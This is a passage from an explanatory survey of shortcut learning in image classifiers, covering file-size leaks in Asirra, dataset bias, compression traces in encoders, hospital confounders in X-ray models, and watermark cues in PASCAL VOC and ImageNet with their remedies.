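For texture, Golle measured how closely each picture matched each of a set of 5-by-5-pixel tiles, which gave an accuracy of 80.4%. The two methods together reached 82.7%, enough to solve a twelve-picture puzzle 10.3% of the time. Golle points out that Asirra's developers had estimated 0.2% for attacks by machine vision.

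A small tile could match carpet as easily as fur, and a brown cell in the grid could be a Labrador or a sofa, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier used the animals or their surroundings. Still, it got more than four in five pictures right using only colours and small textures, so a similar score from a neural network doesn't prove that the network recognises the shape of an animal. The small network in ESIEE's tutorial, for instance, reached 81.8% on Microsoft's archive.

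A result from 2026 also suggests that dog pictures contain more detail. Clark and colleagues applied a Laplace filter to their test pictures. This filter compares each pixel with its neighbours, so it gives zero on a smooth surface and a large value at an edge. It has no trained weights. They divided its average response in the area reserved for the logo by its average over the whole picture:

| | Cat pictures | Dog pictures |
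|---|---|---|
| Without the logo | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| With the logo | 1.79 | 1.58 |

The same logo raises the ratio more for cats than for dogs. The small difference between them without the logo could be noise, but the difference with it is about eight times its standard error. If dog pictures have more edges elsewhere, the logo's edges make up a smaller share of the total, which would explain the lower ratio. Pictures with more edges would also tend to produce larger JPEG files, which fits the leak of 2009.

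This evidence is indirect, though. The ratio doesn't measure the total amount of edges, and the pictures come from the smaller Kaggle upload, not Microsoft's archive. The logo also stands out more on dark surfaces, so darker cats could produce the same effect. That explanation seems less likely, because the logo raised the relative brightness of its area by almost the same amount in both classes (0.42 for cats and 0.41 for dogs).

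### Guessing which collection a picture comes from

File size separates two classes within one collection, but differences between collections are often much larger. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of 12 well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

Some of this is unsurprising, because a collection of street scenes differs from a collection of single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cut-out cars from five collections. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing, even though all the collections were supposed to show the same thing. Torralba and Efros describe several possible causes, including people's choices about which pictures to include and photographers' habits. For example, most pictures of mugs that they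 found through an image search had the handle on the right.

The problem persists in collections of millions of pictures from all over the internet. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested three such collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A modern network identified which collection a new picture came from with 84.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 33%. People averaged about 45% on the same task, so most of the information the network used was not obvious to the eye.

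Liu and He also ran a control in which they drew three artificial "collections" at random from a single real one. The network could memorise the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Its success on the real collections must therefore come from patterns that differ between those collections.

Those patterns may come partly from traces of how the pictures were stored. Liu and He tried to destroy such traces by blurring the pictures, adding noise or shrinking them. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. It was about 68% even with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which retain hardly any fine compression traces.

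Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, converted pictures into forms that keep only one kind of information. Accuracy on the same three collections was about 73% with either outlines alone or a map of how far each part of the scene is from the camera, and around 65% with written descriptions. Reducing every picture to its average colour lowered accuracy to just under 50%, still clearly better than guessing.

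Much of the difference between the collections thus lies in what the pictures show. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people, for example, while DataComp has many product pictures and graphics on plain backgrounds. A high score at guessing the collection therefore doesn't prove that a network uses camera or compression traces. Whatever the network uses, combining collections is risky. If a developer took all the cats from Asirra and all the dogs from the tidier Oxford collection, a network could label the animals by recognising the collection.

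### Camera and compression traces in modern encoders

Developers now rarely train an image classifier from random weights. They often take an encoder that someone else has trained and train only a small classifier on the numbers it produces. One widely used encoder, CLIP, learned by matching pictures from the internet to their captions. Ideally, its numbers would describe the picture's content and be unaffected by how the file was made.

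Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested dozens of encoders for traces of how pictures were processed and taken. They left each encoder unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its output. Some classifiers predicted how a picture had been processed, such as how strongly it had been compressed or whether it had been sharpened. Others predicted the camera's maker or settings such as exposure. Owners of a particular camera may prefer certain subjects, which could help a classifier guess the camera from the picture's content, so the researchers hid most of each picture in the camera tests.

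Many encoders retained these traces, and those trained on pictures with text, such as CLIP, generally retained the most. This may be because other methods deliberately vary the colours and sharpness of the training pictures, which trains the network to ignore such differences, while image-and-text training usually varies them much less.

Ramos and colleagues also tested whether these traces affect classification, since an encoder can record a trace without it changing any later answer. They assigned each test picture the label of the most similar pictures in a labelled set. In one version, the labelled pictures of the correct class had a different compression setting from the test picture, while those of all other classes shared its setting. Accuracy fell, because some encoders placed pictures with the same compression closer together than pictures of the same kind of object. Accuracy rose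 when the correct class shared the test picture's setting.

These arrangements are extreme, since compression and label would seldom line up so neatly in an ordinary collection. But the result changes what one should expect from a leak like the one in Asirra. A network trained from random weights has to learn to detect compression traces, and may never do so if they help only a little, whereas an encoder that already records them makes them available from the start.

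### Hospitals, scanners and diagnoses

Traces of an image's source cause serious problems when the source also predicts the label. The standard example is a pneumonia detector that identified hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and 42,396 from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH scans and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans, and a network could tell which of the two a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time. Identifying the hospital could therefore supply much of a good score.

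Suppose a program ignores the lungs and calls every Mount Sinai scan "pneumonia" and every other scan "healthy". From the figures above, it would find 91.5% of the pneumonia cases and correctly clear 79.9% of the others. For a rule with only two answers, the AUROC is the average of these:

(0.915 + 0.799) / 2 ≈ 0.86

The network that Zech and colleagues trained on scans from both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on new scans from those sources. A rule that uses only the hospital where a scan was taken achieves most of that score. On scans from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data, the network's AUROC was 0.815.

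That drop could have other causes, such as different patients or different standards for diagnosing pneumonia. Zech and colleagues therefore selected training scans so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. This improved the network's score on tests with the same imbalance but not on scans from Indiana. As with the planted logo, deliberately changing the cue provides stronger evidence than the original drop.

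The problem returned when researchers hurried to build detectors for COVID-19. Many took chest X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another, older one, so an image's source almost perfectly predicted its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors and found that they performed almost perfectly on new X-rays from the same sources but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as text markers and the edges of the image.

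In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict a deliberately absurd label, whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. The AUROC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Diet presumably isn't directly visible in a knee X-ray, but the image can reveal the clinic, the equipment and the patient's sex, and diet varies with all of these.

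The study is useful because its scores are modest. Few people would believe that a network can tell from a knee image whether someone eats refried beans, but an AUROC of 0.73 for an early sign of disease could easily be mistaken for a discovery. A medical study that reports a score in this range needs to show how well the clinic and the equipment alone predict the diagnosis.

### Detectors of generated images that detect JPEG

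Programs for distinguishing photographs from AI-generated pictures have a similar problem, because the two kinds of picture usually come from different sources. Photographs from the internet are mostly JPEG files in many shapes. Researchers who generate pictures themselves often save them in a few fixed sizes as PNG files, which lose no detail.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found both differences in GenImage, a large collection for training such detectors. A detector trained on it can do well by labelling every picture without JPEG traces as generated, but it then fails on generated pictures saved as JPEG. This is a serious weakness because websites routinely compress uploaded pictures.

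Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated pictures in the same way as the photographs and selected photographs of similar size. Detectors trained on the corrected data were less affected by compression and were more than 11 percentage points better at recognising pictures from generators not used in training. This suggests that the easy cues of compression and size had kept the detectors from learning more general signs of generation.

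Later work goes further by making each generated picture from a photograph, so that the two share a subject and size. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, do this with the part of an image generator that compresses a picture into numbers and reconstructs it. The reconstruction looks almost identical to the photograph but contains traces of the generator, so a detector trained on such pairs has far fewer other differences to learn from.

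Whether a trace is spurious depends on the use here too. A detector of generated images is supposed to find invisible traces of how a picture was made, so a trace isn't spurious just because it is low-level. A generator's traces persist as long as people use that generator, although heavy processing can weaken them. But the difference between PNG and JPEG disappears as soon as anyone saves the file again.

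### The story of the tank detector

Many introductions to this subject use an older story. In a common version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network worked perfectly on the researchers' photographs, including those held out from training, but failed when the army tried it. Somebody then noticed that the pictures with tanks had all been taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

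Nobody has produced a first-hand account of the tank story. Gwern Branwen, who collected versions of it for his essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found that they disagree about basic details, including whose army it was and whether the network had learned the weather, the time of day or something about the film. He concluded that the story probably never happened as told. Researchers did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the 1960s, which may have given the story its setting.

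The mechanism in the tank story is believable, since the day of the shoot would affect both the light and whether tanks were present. But the story can't be traced to a source, so it adds no evidence to the hospital studies, which describe the same kind of failure with data that others can examine.

### Predicting the label without looking at the picture

The Asirra leak suggests an easy audit for any labelled collection. The auditor tries to predict the label from properties of the files alone. If a simple classifier does better than chance on files it was not trained on, the collection contains an artefact, or at least a cue that needs explaining.

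A useful audit records each file's size in bytes, width and height, ratio of bytes to pixels, format, JPEG quantization table and any stored camera information or date. It also records file and folder names, since they may reveal the source. fchollet's Keras example deletes 1,590 files that lack the letters "JFIF" without counting cats and dogs separately. If the missing letters had nothing to do with the animal, about 795 of those files should be cats, give or take 40. A larger imbalance would mean that the storage format is a cue to the animal.

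Hernandez-Castro and colleagues also applied their method to HumanAuth, a puzzle that asks people to pick out pictures of nature. Its source code came with 45 pictures of nature and 68 of other things. A classifier using file properties reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for always choosing the larger class. Another classifier, which did not use the three most informative properties, still reached 75.2%, but it recognised only 17 of the 45 nature pictures and all 68 of the others. When classes differ in size, auditors should report the AUROC or the accuracy for each class, because overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one of them.

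An audit can also exaggerate a leak, as happened with HumanAuth. To test a proposed defence, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues made 20,000 pictures by placing a translucent logo at random positions on the originals. A classifier reached 92.7% accuracy on these, but there were only 113 originals, and copies of the same picture were in both the training and the test portions. The researchers attribute the high accuracy to this repetition. An auditor has to keep all copies of a picture in the same portion. ESIEE's tutorial warns of a related problem with cats and dogs, where a random split may put photographs of the same animal in both portions.

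In *Automatically catching spurious correlations in ML datasets*, Aditya and Snorrason describe a tool from their company, Cleanlab, that automatically scores how closely properties such as darkness, blur, unusual size and unusual shape correlate with the label. Lower scores mean a closer association. In their demonstration, they darkened all the pictures of chicken wings in a set that also contained french fries. Darkness scored 0.03, while unusual size scored 0.52. A network trained on these pictures classified about 50% of normal ones correctly, compared with 75% after training on unaltered pictures.

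The demonstration comes from the tool's makers, and it is an easy test because the planted difference affected a whole class. It doesn't establish how the tool would handle a weak natural leak like Asirra's. The tool also checks only a fixed list of visible properties, so it would detect unusual dimensions but not necessarily a difference in JPEG settings between two cameras.

An audit should treat related properties as a group. Removing file size but keeping measurements that depend on it, as in the Asirra study, makes a leak look harder to fix than it is. Repeating the audit on the resized pictures the network will receive is also useful, because a network that receives only pixels can be influenced by a difference in sharpness but not by a file date.

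If the audit finds a leak, saving every picture at the same size and quality removes some of the differences, but it cannot restore detail already lost to heavy compression. For a network that is already trained, an edit test is more direct. The tester saves the same test pictures at several JPEG qualities and checks whether the network's answers shift towards one class. A general loss of accuracy would only show that the network depends on fine detail, but a consistent shift from "cat" to "dog" as quality rises would suggest that it uses detail or compression level as evidence for dogs.

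## Watermarks and logos in published image collections

A watermark is much easier to see than a difference in file size, but the people who build large collections rarely look at every picture. They usually type the name of a class into a search engine and keep the results that show the right object. If one agency supplies many of the apple pictures on the web and prints its name on all of them, the search returns many apple pictures with the same mark. The agency is a confounder, like the photographer who marks his pictures and mostly photographs dogs. Checking the labels doesn't help, because the marked pictures are labelled correctly.

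### The source tag on the PASCAL VOC horses

About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007 carry a source tag, a line of copyright text at the bottom or bottom left. The collection, which has 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, was a popular benchmark for years before anyone reported this. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) compared two classifiers on the collection and found that only one had learned to rely on such artefacts. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studied the tag in more detail. The tag occurs in both the training and the test pictures, so a classifier that uses it gets a better test score.

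One classifier was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older method that measures edge patterns in small patches and summarises them for the whole picture, for each of three strips and for each of four quarters. It then multiplies each of these measurements by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Because the tag is always in about the same place, it always affects the same measurements, and the classifier can give them a large weight.

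The problem was hard to detect from the test scores. These are average precisions, which are high when a classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45 on horses and the deep network scored 81.60, although the deep network was 12 points better on average over the 20 classes. A weak model that nearly matches a strong one on a single class may be using an artefact, but these two models also scored about the same on chairs and sofas, where nobody has reported a tag.

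Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the tag through a heat map. The reliability of heat maps is disputed, but the researchers also edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

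These edits are good evidence that the classifier used the tag, but Lapuschkin and colleagues show them on selected pictures and don't report how often the answer changed. The sports car also stood on a green meadow, which may already have raised its score for "horse". Repeating the edits on a few hundred photographs of cars in ordinary streets would show how strong the effect is.

The tag can account for only part of the classifier's score for horses. Four fifths of the horse pictures don't have it, so even if the classifier ranked every tagged picture at the top, those pictures would contribute only about 20 of the 80 points. The classifier must have recognised many of the untagged pictures from other cues, such as the hurdles at riding competitions.

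A tag that appears on a fifth of the horses and on almost nothing else is also a one-sided cue. A picture with the tag almost certainly shows a horse, but the tag's absence multiplies the odds of "horse" only by 0.8, which lowers a probability of 50% to 44%. The logo that Clark and colleagues planted on their dogs was informative in both directions, because its absence divided the odds of "dog" by four. A classifier that relied on the source tag would therefore mainly risk misclassifying tagged pictures of other things. It would do little worse on untagged horses, unless the tag had kept it from learning other features of horses.

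The deep network may have ignored the tag because of its training history rather than its design. It had already been trained on ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses, so it could recognise horses before it was trained on PASCAL VOC. The researchers had also made each picture square by repeating its border pixels. This gave many aeroplane pictures a strip of plain blue, an artefact that the network used as evidence for "aeroplane". Its answers changed strongly when the researchers filled the border differently.

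### Clever Hans

Researchers often call a classifier like the one that used the source tag a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that a careful examination found Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions, and that hiding their faces, in effect an edit test, left him unable to answer.

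The survey notes that authors seldom define the term formally, and treats it as another name for a shortcut. The comparison with Hans is apt in that his questioners unknowingly supplied the cue, much as the makers of PASCAL VOC supplied the tags, which the word "shortcut" doesn't convey.

### Cartons and apples in ImageNet

ImageNet is far larger than PASCAL VOC, and many developers start from networks pretrained on it, so its artefacts can spread to other uses. Its best-known watermark is in the "carton" class. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of the training images in this class have Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. Presumably, manufacturers marked their product photographs and a search for cartons returned them.

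None of the 50 carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, has the mark. If the training and validation pictures were random draws from the same source and 10% of all carton pictures had the mark, a validation set without any would occur only about once in 200 draws. Either the true share is below 10% or the two sets differ in some way.

Unlike the source tag on the horses, the carton mark can't raise a network's ordinary test score. ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the cartons, compared with 76% of pictures overall. The low figure is consistent with the network having learned to look for the mark, but cartons may simply be hard to tell from crates and other boxes.

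Boreiko and colleagues counted the watermarks in ImageNet's "Granny Smith" class by hand. They found them on 90 of the 1,300 training pictures, and 53 of those came from one picture agency, iStockphoto. Other ImageNet classes contain watermarks too, but apparently none has so many of a single kind.

The researchers added an imitation of this mark to the test pictures to find out whether networks used it. In the table, precision is the share of pictures the networks labelled "Granny Smith" that show a Granny Smith apple.

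| Network | Overall accuracy without and with the mark | "Granny Smith" precision without and with the mark |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0%, 62.3% | 90.3%, 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes | 57.5%, 50.4% | 61.1%, 43.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6%, 84.1% | 90.3%, 68.3% |

The mark made all three networks mislabel more pictures as Granny Smith apples. EfficientNet-B7 was trained on JFT-300M, a private collection of about 300 million pictures, as well as ImageNet. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that JFT-300M has the same artefact, but that doesn't follow, because the network could have learned the association from ImageNet.

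### Other classes that react to Chinese characters

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested whether Chinese watermarks affect classes other than carton. They made four marked copies of each of 998 ImageNet pictures, adding seven random Chinese characters to one copy, Latin letters to another, Hindi characters to the third and digits to the fourth. They ran 20 networks on all the pictures and recorded the score for each of the 1,000 classes. For each class they calculated an AUROC, which here is the probability that a random marked picture scores higher than a random unmarked one.

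The Chinese characters strongly affected the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Latin letters had a weaker effect and mostly raised the scores of classes that naturally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters. Some scores fell when the characters appeared, so the absence of a mark can also count as evidence for a class.

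The study doesn't count watermarks in the training pictures of brooms or safes, so it can't show that each of these classes has an artefact like the one on the cartons. A network calculates all its class scores from the same internal features, so a feature that responds to Chinese characters can change hundreds of scores, including those of classes whose training pictures have no marks. A class score can also rise for every marked picture without becoming the highest, which leaves the network's answer unchanged.

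The comparison with other scripts is a useful control, but Chinese characters also have more strokes than Latin letters or digits. Adding meaningless shapes with equally dense strokes would help show whether the networks react to the script or to its visual complexity.

### How ImageNet-W measures reliance on the carton mark

Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W to measure how strongly networks react to the carton mark. They wrote the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times across each of ImageNet's validation pictures, in thin, half-transparent white characters. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the six characters are 36 pixels high and span almost the full width.

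Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the 19 models tested. Seven are versions of ResNet-50, which was especially sensitive, and the other 12 lost only about 6 points. But carton pictures became easier to classify. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy without the mark | Change with the mark, all pictures | Change with the mark, carton pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
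| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16, a larger one | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained with captions | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| SWAG ViT-H/14 | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |

The larger models lose less accuracy overall, but most of them still use the mark as evidence for cartons. MAE ViT-H/14 was trained first to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures and then to classify the pictures. It loses only 3.5 points overall, but it labels 15 more of the 50 carton pictures correctly with the mark than without it. SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures before it learned ImageNet's classes, labels nine more correctly.

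CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, so it did not need ImageNet's labels. It still classifies six more carton pictures correctly when the watermark is added. Li and colleagues found carton photographs with similar watermarks in LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures used to train other versions of CLIP, so the factories' marks had evidently reached more than one collection.

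However, six pictures are weak evidence. Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set with only ten carton pictures. This version of CLIP gained none of them, and another version, trained on two billion pictures from LAION, gained three. The evidence that text-trained models use the carton mark is therefore much weaker than the evidence for ResNet-50.

These versions of CLIP date from 2021 and 2022, and the results may not hold for the chatbots of 2026, which were trained on different pictures and answer in words. The same test would be easy to run on a chatbot. A tester could show it pictures of ordinary objects with and without the mark, ask what each picture shows, and count how often the mark changes the answer to "carton". As a control, the tester could replace the mark with equally dense but meaningless strokes.

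### What a loss of accuracy shows about one class

ResNet-50's loss of 26.7 points may include errors other than mistaking pictures for cartons, because a mark across the middle of a picture also hides part of the object, and its lines can resemble other things. Boreiko and colleagues found that the lines in the iStockphoto mark look like features of the classes "bow", "safety pin" and "reel".

Almost all of CLIP's loss of 4.4 points must have a cause other than pictures being mislabelled "carton". Its average probability for "carton" over all the marked pictures was only about 0.07%. If the whole loss had come from pictures that it now labelled "carton", the average probability of "carton" on those pictures would have been less than 2%, which is far too low to be the top answer in practice. For ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose from 0.07% to 7.6%, so false "carton" labels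 could account for much of its loss, but the published averages don't show how much.

The published percentages for Granny Smith apples are consistent with a test set containing 30 pictures of them. If each of the 1,000 classes had 30 pictures, the full set had 30,000, and ResNet-50 made about 4,100 more errors when the mark was present. The number of pictures it wrongly labelled "Granny Smith" rose from 3 to 22, so that label accounts for at most 19 of the additional errors, or less than half a percent. This is still more than an even share, which would be about four additional errors per class.

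A large effect on one class can also be hard to see in an overall score. Only 50 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set are of cartons, so a 40-point gain in accuracy on cartons raises overall accuracy by 0.04 points.

Li and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 with other texts. Its overall accuracy fell by 6.1 points with the Chinese numerals from one to six and by 6.4 with the English word "shortcut". But its accuracy on cartons rose by 22 points with the numerals and only 8 with the English word. Two marks can therefore lower overall accuracy by about the same amount even though the network associates one of them much more strongly with a particular class. To learn whether a network uses a mark as evidence for cartons, researchers have to report how many pictures of other things it labels "carton" with and without the mark.

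The wording of the mark also matters. The Chinese word for "shortcut" reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than four times as much as the Chinese numerals, which have simpler shapes, although Li and colleagues conclude that the networks react to the presence of a watermark, not its content. They chose that word partly because it had the largest effect and looked most like the marks on the real cartons, so ImageNet-W is closer to a worst case than to a typical watermark.

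### Removing one shortcut while another remains

A collection can contain several artefacts, and a remedy for one may leave the others in place or strengthen them. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built UrbanCars to test the idea under controlled conditions.

Each UrbanCars picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The network has to classify the car as a city car, such as a saloon, or a country car, such as a pickup truck. In the 8,000 training pictures, 95% of the city cars stand in a city street and 95% have a city object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. The country cars appear on country roads and beside farm animals in the same proportions. The two cues are independent, so both point to the wrong class in only 0.25% of the pictures, or 20 in all.

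After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 was 97.6% accurate on pictures with these proportions. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading and by 11.2 points when only the object was. When both were misleading, it fell by 69.2 points to 28.4%, which is worse than guessing.

Bayes' rule explains why the combined loss isn't just the sum of the two losses. Each cue is 19 times as common with one type of car as with the other. If the street suggests a city car and the cow suggests a country car, the cues cancel out and the network can rely on the car itself. If both suggest the wrong type, the odds are 361 to 1 against the right answer, and even a clearly visible car may not outweigh them.

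Li and colleagues then tried four methods that use labels for one of the cues to discourage reliance on it. When they supplied labels for the background, a misleading object reduced accuracy more with all four methods than it had before. With Domain Independent, which trains a separate decision rule for each kind of background, the drop grew from 11.3 to 27.0 points. They interpret this as greater reliance on the object. The accuracies for each group of pictures, calculated from the published drops and shown in the table, suggest another explanation.

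| Which cue misleads | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after Domain Independent training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Background only | 83.2% | 96.9% |
| Object only | 86.5% | 67.7% |
| Both | 29.3% | 69.5% |

When only the object is misleading, the network trained with Domain Independent does worse than the ordinary network because it no longer uses the background, which is correct in those pictures and helps the ordinary network. When both cues are misleading, it does 40 points better. Averaged over both kinds of background, a misleading object lowers the ordinary network's score by 33 points and this one's by 28, so by that measure it relies slightly less on the object. For the other three methods, the drop is between 32 and 40 points, so any increase in reliance on the object is much smaller than the published gaps suggest.

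The strengthening was real with CutMix, a common training technique that pastes a piece of one training picture into another and mixes their labels. On UrbanCars, it increased the average drop in accuracy from a misleading background from 37 to 65 points, and accuracy fell to 10% when both cues were misleading. CutMix reduces the drop on ImageNet-W, so a technique that helps against one artefact can do serious harm with another.

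Shortcuts that haven't been identified in advance are also harder to correct, because networks learn different cues at different times. After one pass through the UrbanCars pictures, the network's answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. A method called EIIL infers the shortcut from the answers of a network trained this briefly. With one pass, it reduced the drop in accuracy from a misleading background to 4.2 points but left a drop of 24.7 points from a misleading object. With two passes, the drops were 21.5 and 6.8 points.

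### Remedies for known watermarks

Developers who know a collection contains watermarks can put random marks on pictures of every class, so that a mark no longer indicates a particular class. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 on pictures with random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The model's accuracy loss on ImageNet-W fell from 25.4 to 5.8 points, and its gain on carton pictures fell from 30 to 14 points.

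Li and colleagues also tested repainting the training pictures in different styles, a remedy for reliance on texture. This raised the gain on carton pictures from 30 to 36 points. The side effect is plausible because, as they point out, repainting keeps the outline of a watermark and can even make it more prominent. But the difference is only three pictures, and the overall loss on ImageNet-W grew by just half a point, so this is much weaker evidence than the result for CutMix on UrbanCars.

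Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on the same internal features. One is trained on unaltered pictures, and each of the others on pictures with one kind of change, such as an added watermark or a different background. Another layer estimates which change a new picture contains, and that estimate sets the weight given to each layer's answer. When both cues in UrbanCars were misleading, the method cut the loss of accuracy from 69.2 to 5.9 points. It requires knowing the kinds of shortcut in advance, though, so it would not protect against a mark that nobody had noticed.

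Bykov and colleagues tried a simpler remedy for developers who reuse a network trained on ImageNet. They ranked the network's features by how strongly they react to Chinese characters, discarded the most sensitive ones and trained a new final layer for 256 other classes. Dropping 0.5% of the features greatly reduced the new classes' sensitivity to the characters, and dropping up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. They did not test whether the new classifier relied more on other artefacts.

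## Backgrounds and objects that accompany the subject

Removing the watermark from a photograph of an apple loses no information about the apple. Backgrounds are harder to judge because they reflect both where the subject is found and how the pictures were collected. Sharks live in the sea, so blue water around a blurred grey shape is fair evidence of a shark. But photographers choose where to stand and what to include, and search engines rank their pictures. A collection can therefore exaggerate a real association between an animal and its surroundings, or contain one that exists only in photographs.

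### How people photograph fish and dogs

Many of ImageNet's pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding one up to the camera. Boreiko and colleagues found that a network had learned this association. When their program changed photographs to increase the network's confidence in the label "tench", human fingers, and sometimes faces, appeared in some of the results. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports the same outcome when an image generator makes the changes.

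Boreiko and colleagues' program often drew a grid for "white shark". Many of the training pictures show parts of the cage that protects the diver taking the photograph. The grid did not appear for "tiger shark" or "hammerhead". In this collection, cage bars can help a network tell one shark from another, unlike sea water.

These experiments show what raises a network's score for a class, but they don't measure how often the network fails without it. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested the tench example on new photographs from Google Images, 40 for each of three situations. The network recognised all 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 under water. It evidently doesn't need hands to recognise a tench, although it was least accurate in the fish's natural habitat.

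That test doesn't show whether hands alone would make the network answer "tench". *Spurious Features Everywhere* tests this for other classes, using real photographs of the companion object alone. Networks consistently classified pictures of bird feeders as "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was there. The photographs are unaltered, so cutting and pasting can't explain the mistake. But ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, so no available label was fully correct. The mistake matters more in a program that counts hummingbirds than in one that has to choose the closest of 1,000 labels.

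Dog collars are a similar case. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) report in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* that a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes correctly classified 55% of ImageNet's training pictures of Rhodesian ridgebacks, but only 24% of those without a collar. If half of the dogs wore collars, the network must have recognised about 86% of those that did.

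Yang and colleagues credit this finding to *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which also describes a milder effect in an ordinary ResNet-50. When that network answered "Rhodesian ridgeback", it was wrong 21% of the time. The error rate was 32% for pictures in which a feature that responds to collars was weak, which implies about 16% for the rest. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 55% and 24%, because they count pictures that the network mistook for ridgebacks, whereas the earlier figures count ridgebacks that were recognised.

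The same method found a background cue for monasteries. The ordinary network misclassified 39% of monastery pictures, but 63% of those in which a feature for greenery was weak. Singla and colleagues point out that such results are correlations. They did not remove collars or trees from the pictures, and pictures without them may be harder to classify for other reasons.

The size of an object can also explain why a network fails to recognize it when an accompanying object is absent. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery* examined an earlier finding that a network has trouble recognizing cups in pictures without a dining table. Some of those pictures show sports stadiums, where a cup may cover only a few pixels after the program shrinks the picture. The network may be relying on tables, or the cup may be too small for it to detect.

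### Cutting pictures apart and recombining them

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, kept the object the same and changed the background. They grouped some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) to make ImageNet-9, which has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per class.

Many ImageNet pictures come with a rectangular box around the object. Xiao and colleagues used a program called GrabCut to find the object's outline inside the box, then checked the test pictures by hand and discarded bad cut-outs. In one version, they filled the whole box with copies of a strip from the surrounding background. They avoided using a neural network to fill the gap because it might, for instance, draw an insect in the hole in a picture of a flower.

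The table gives the percentage accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks on each version of the test pictures. Both were trained on unaltered pictures, the second on about four times as many as the first. Random guessing would be correct 11% of the time.

| Version | What the picture contains | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unaltered photograph | 86.0 | 96.3 |
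| Only-BG-B | Background, with a black box over the object | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| Only-BG-T | Background, with the box filled by more background | 40.5 | 43.6 |
| No-FG | Background, with the object's outline filled in black | 42.2 | 55.8 |
| Only-FG | Object on black | 63.2 | 84.1 |
| Mixed-Same | Object on a background from its own class | 73.8 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | Object on a background from a random class | 53.6 | 75.6 |
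| Mixed-Next | Object on a background from the next class on the list | 48.8 | 71.2 |

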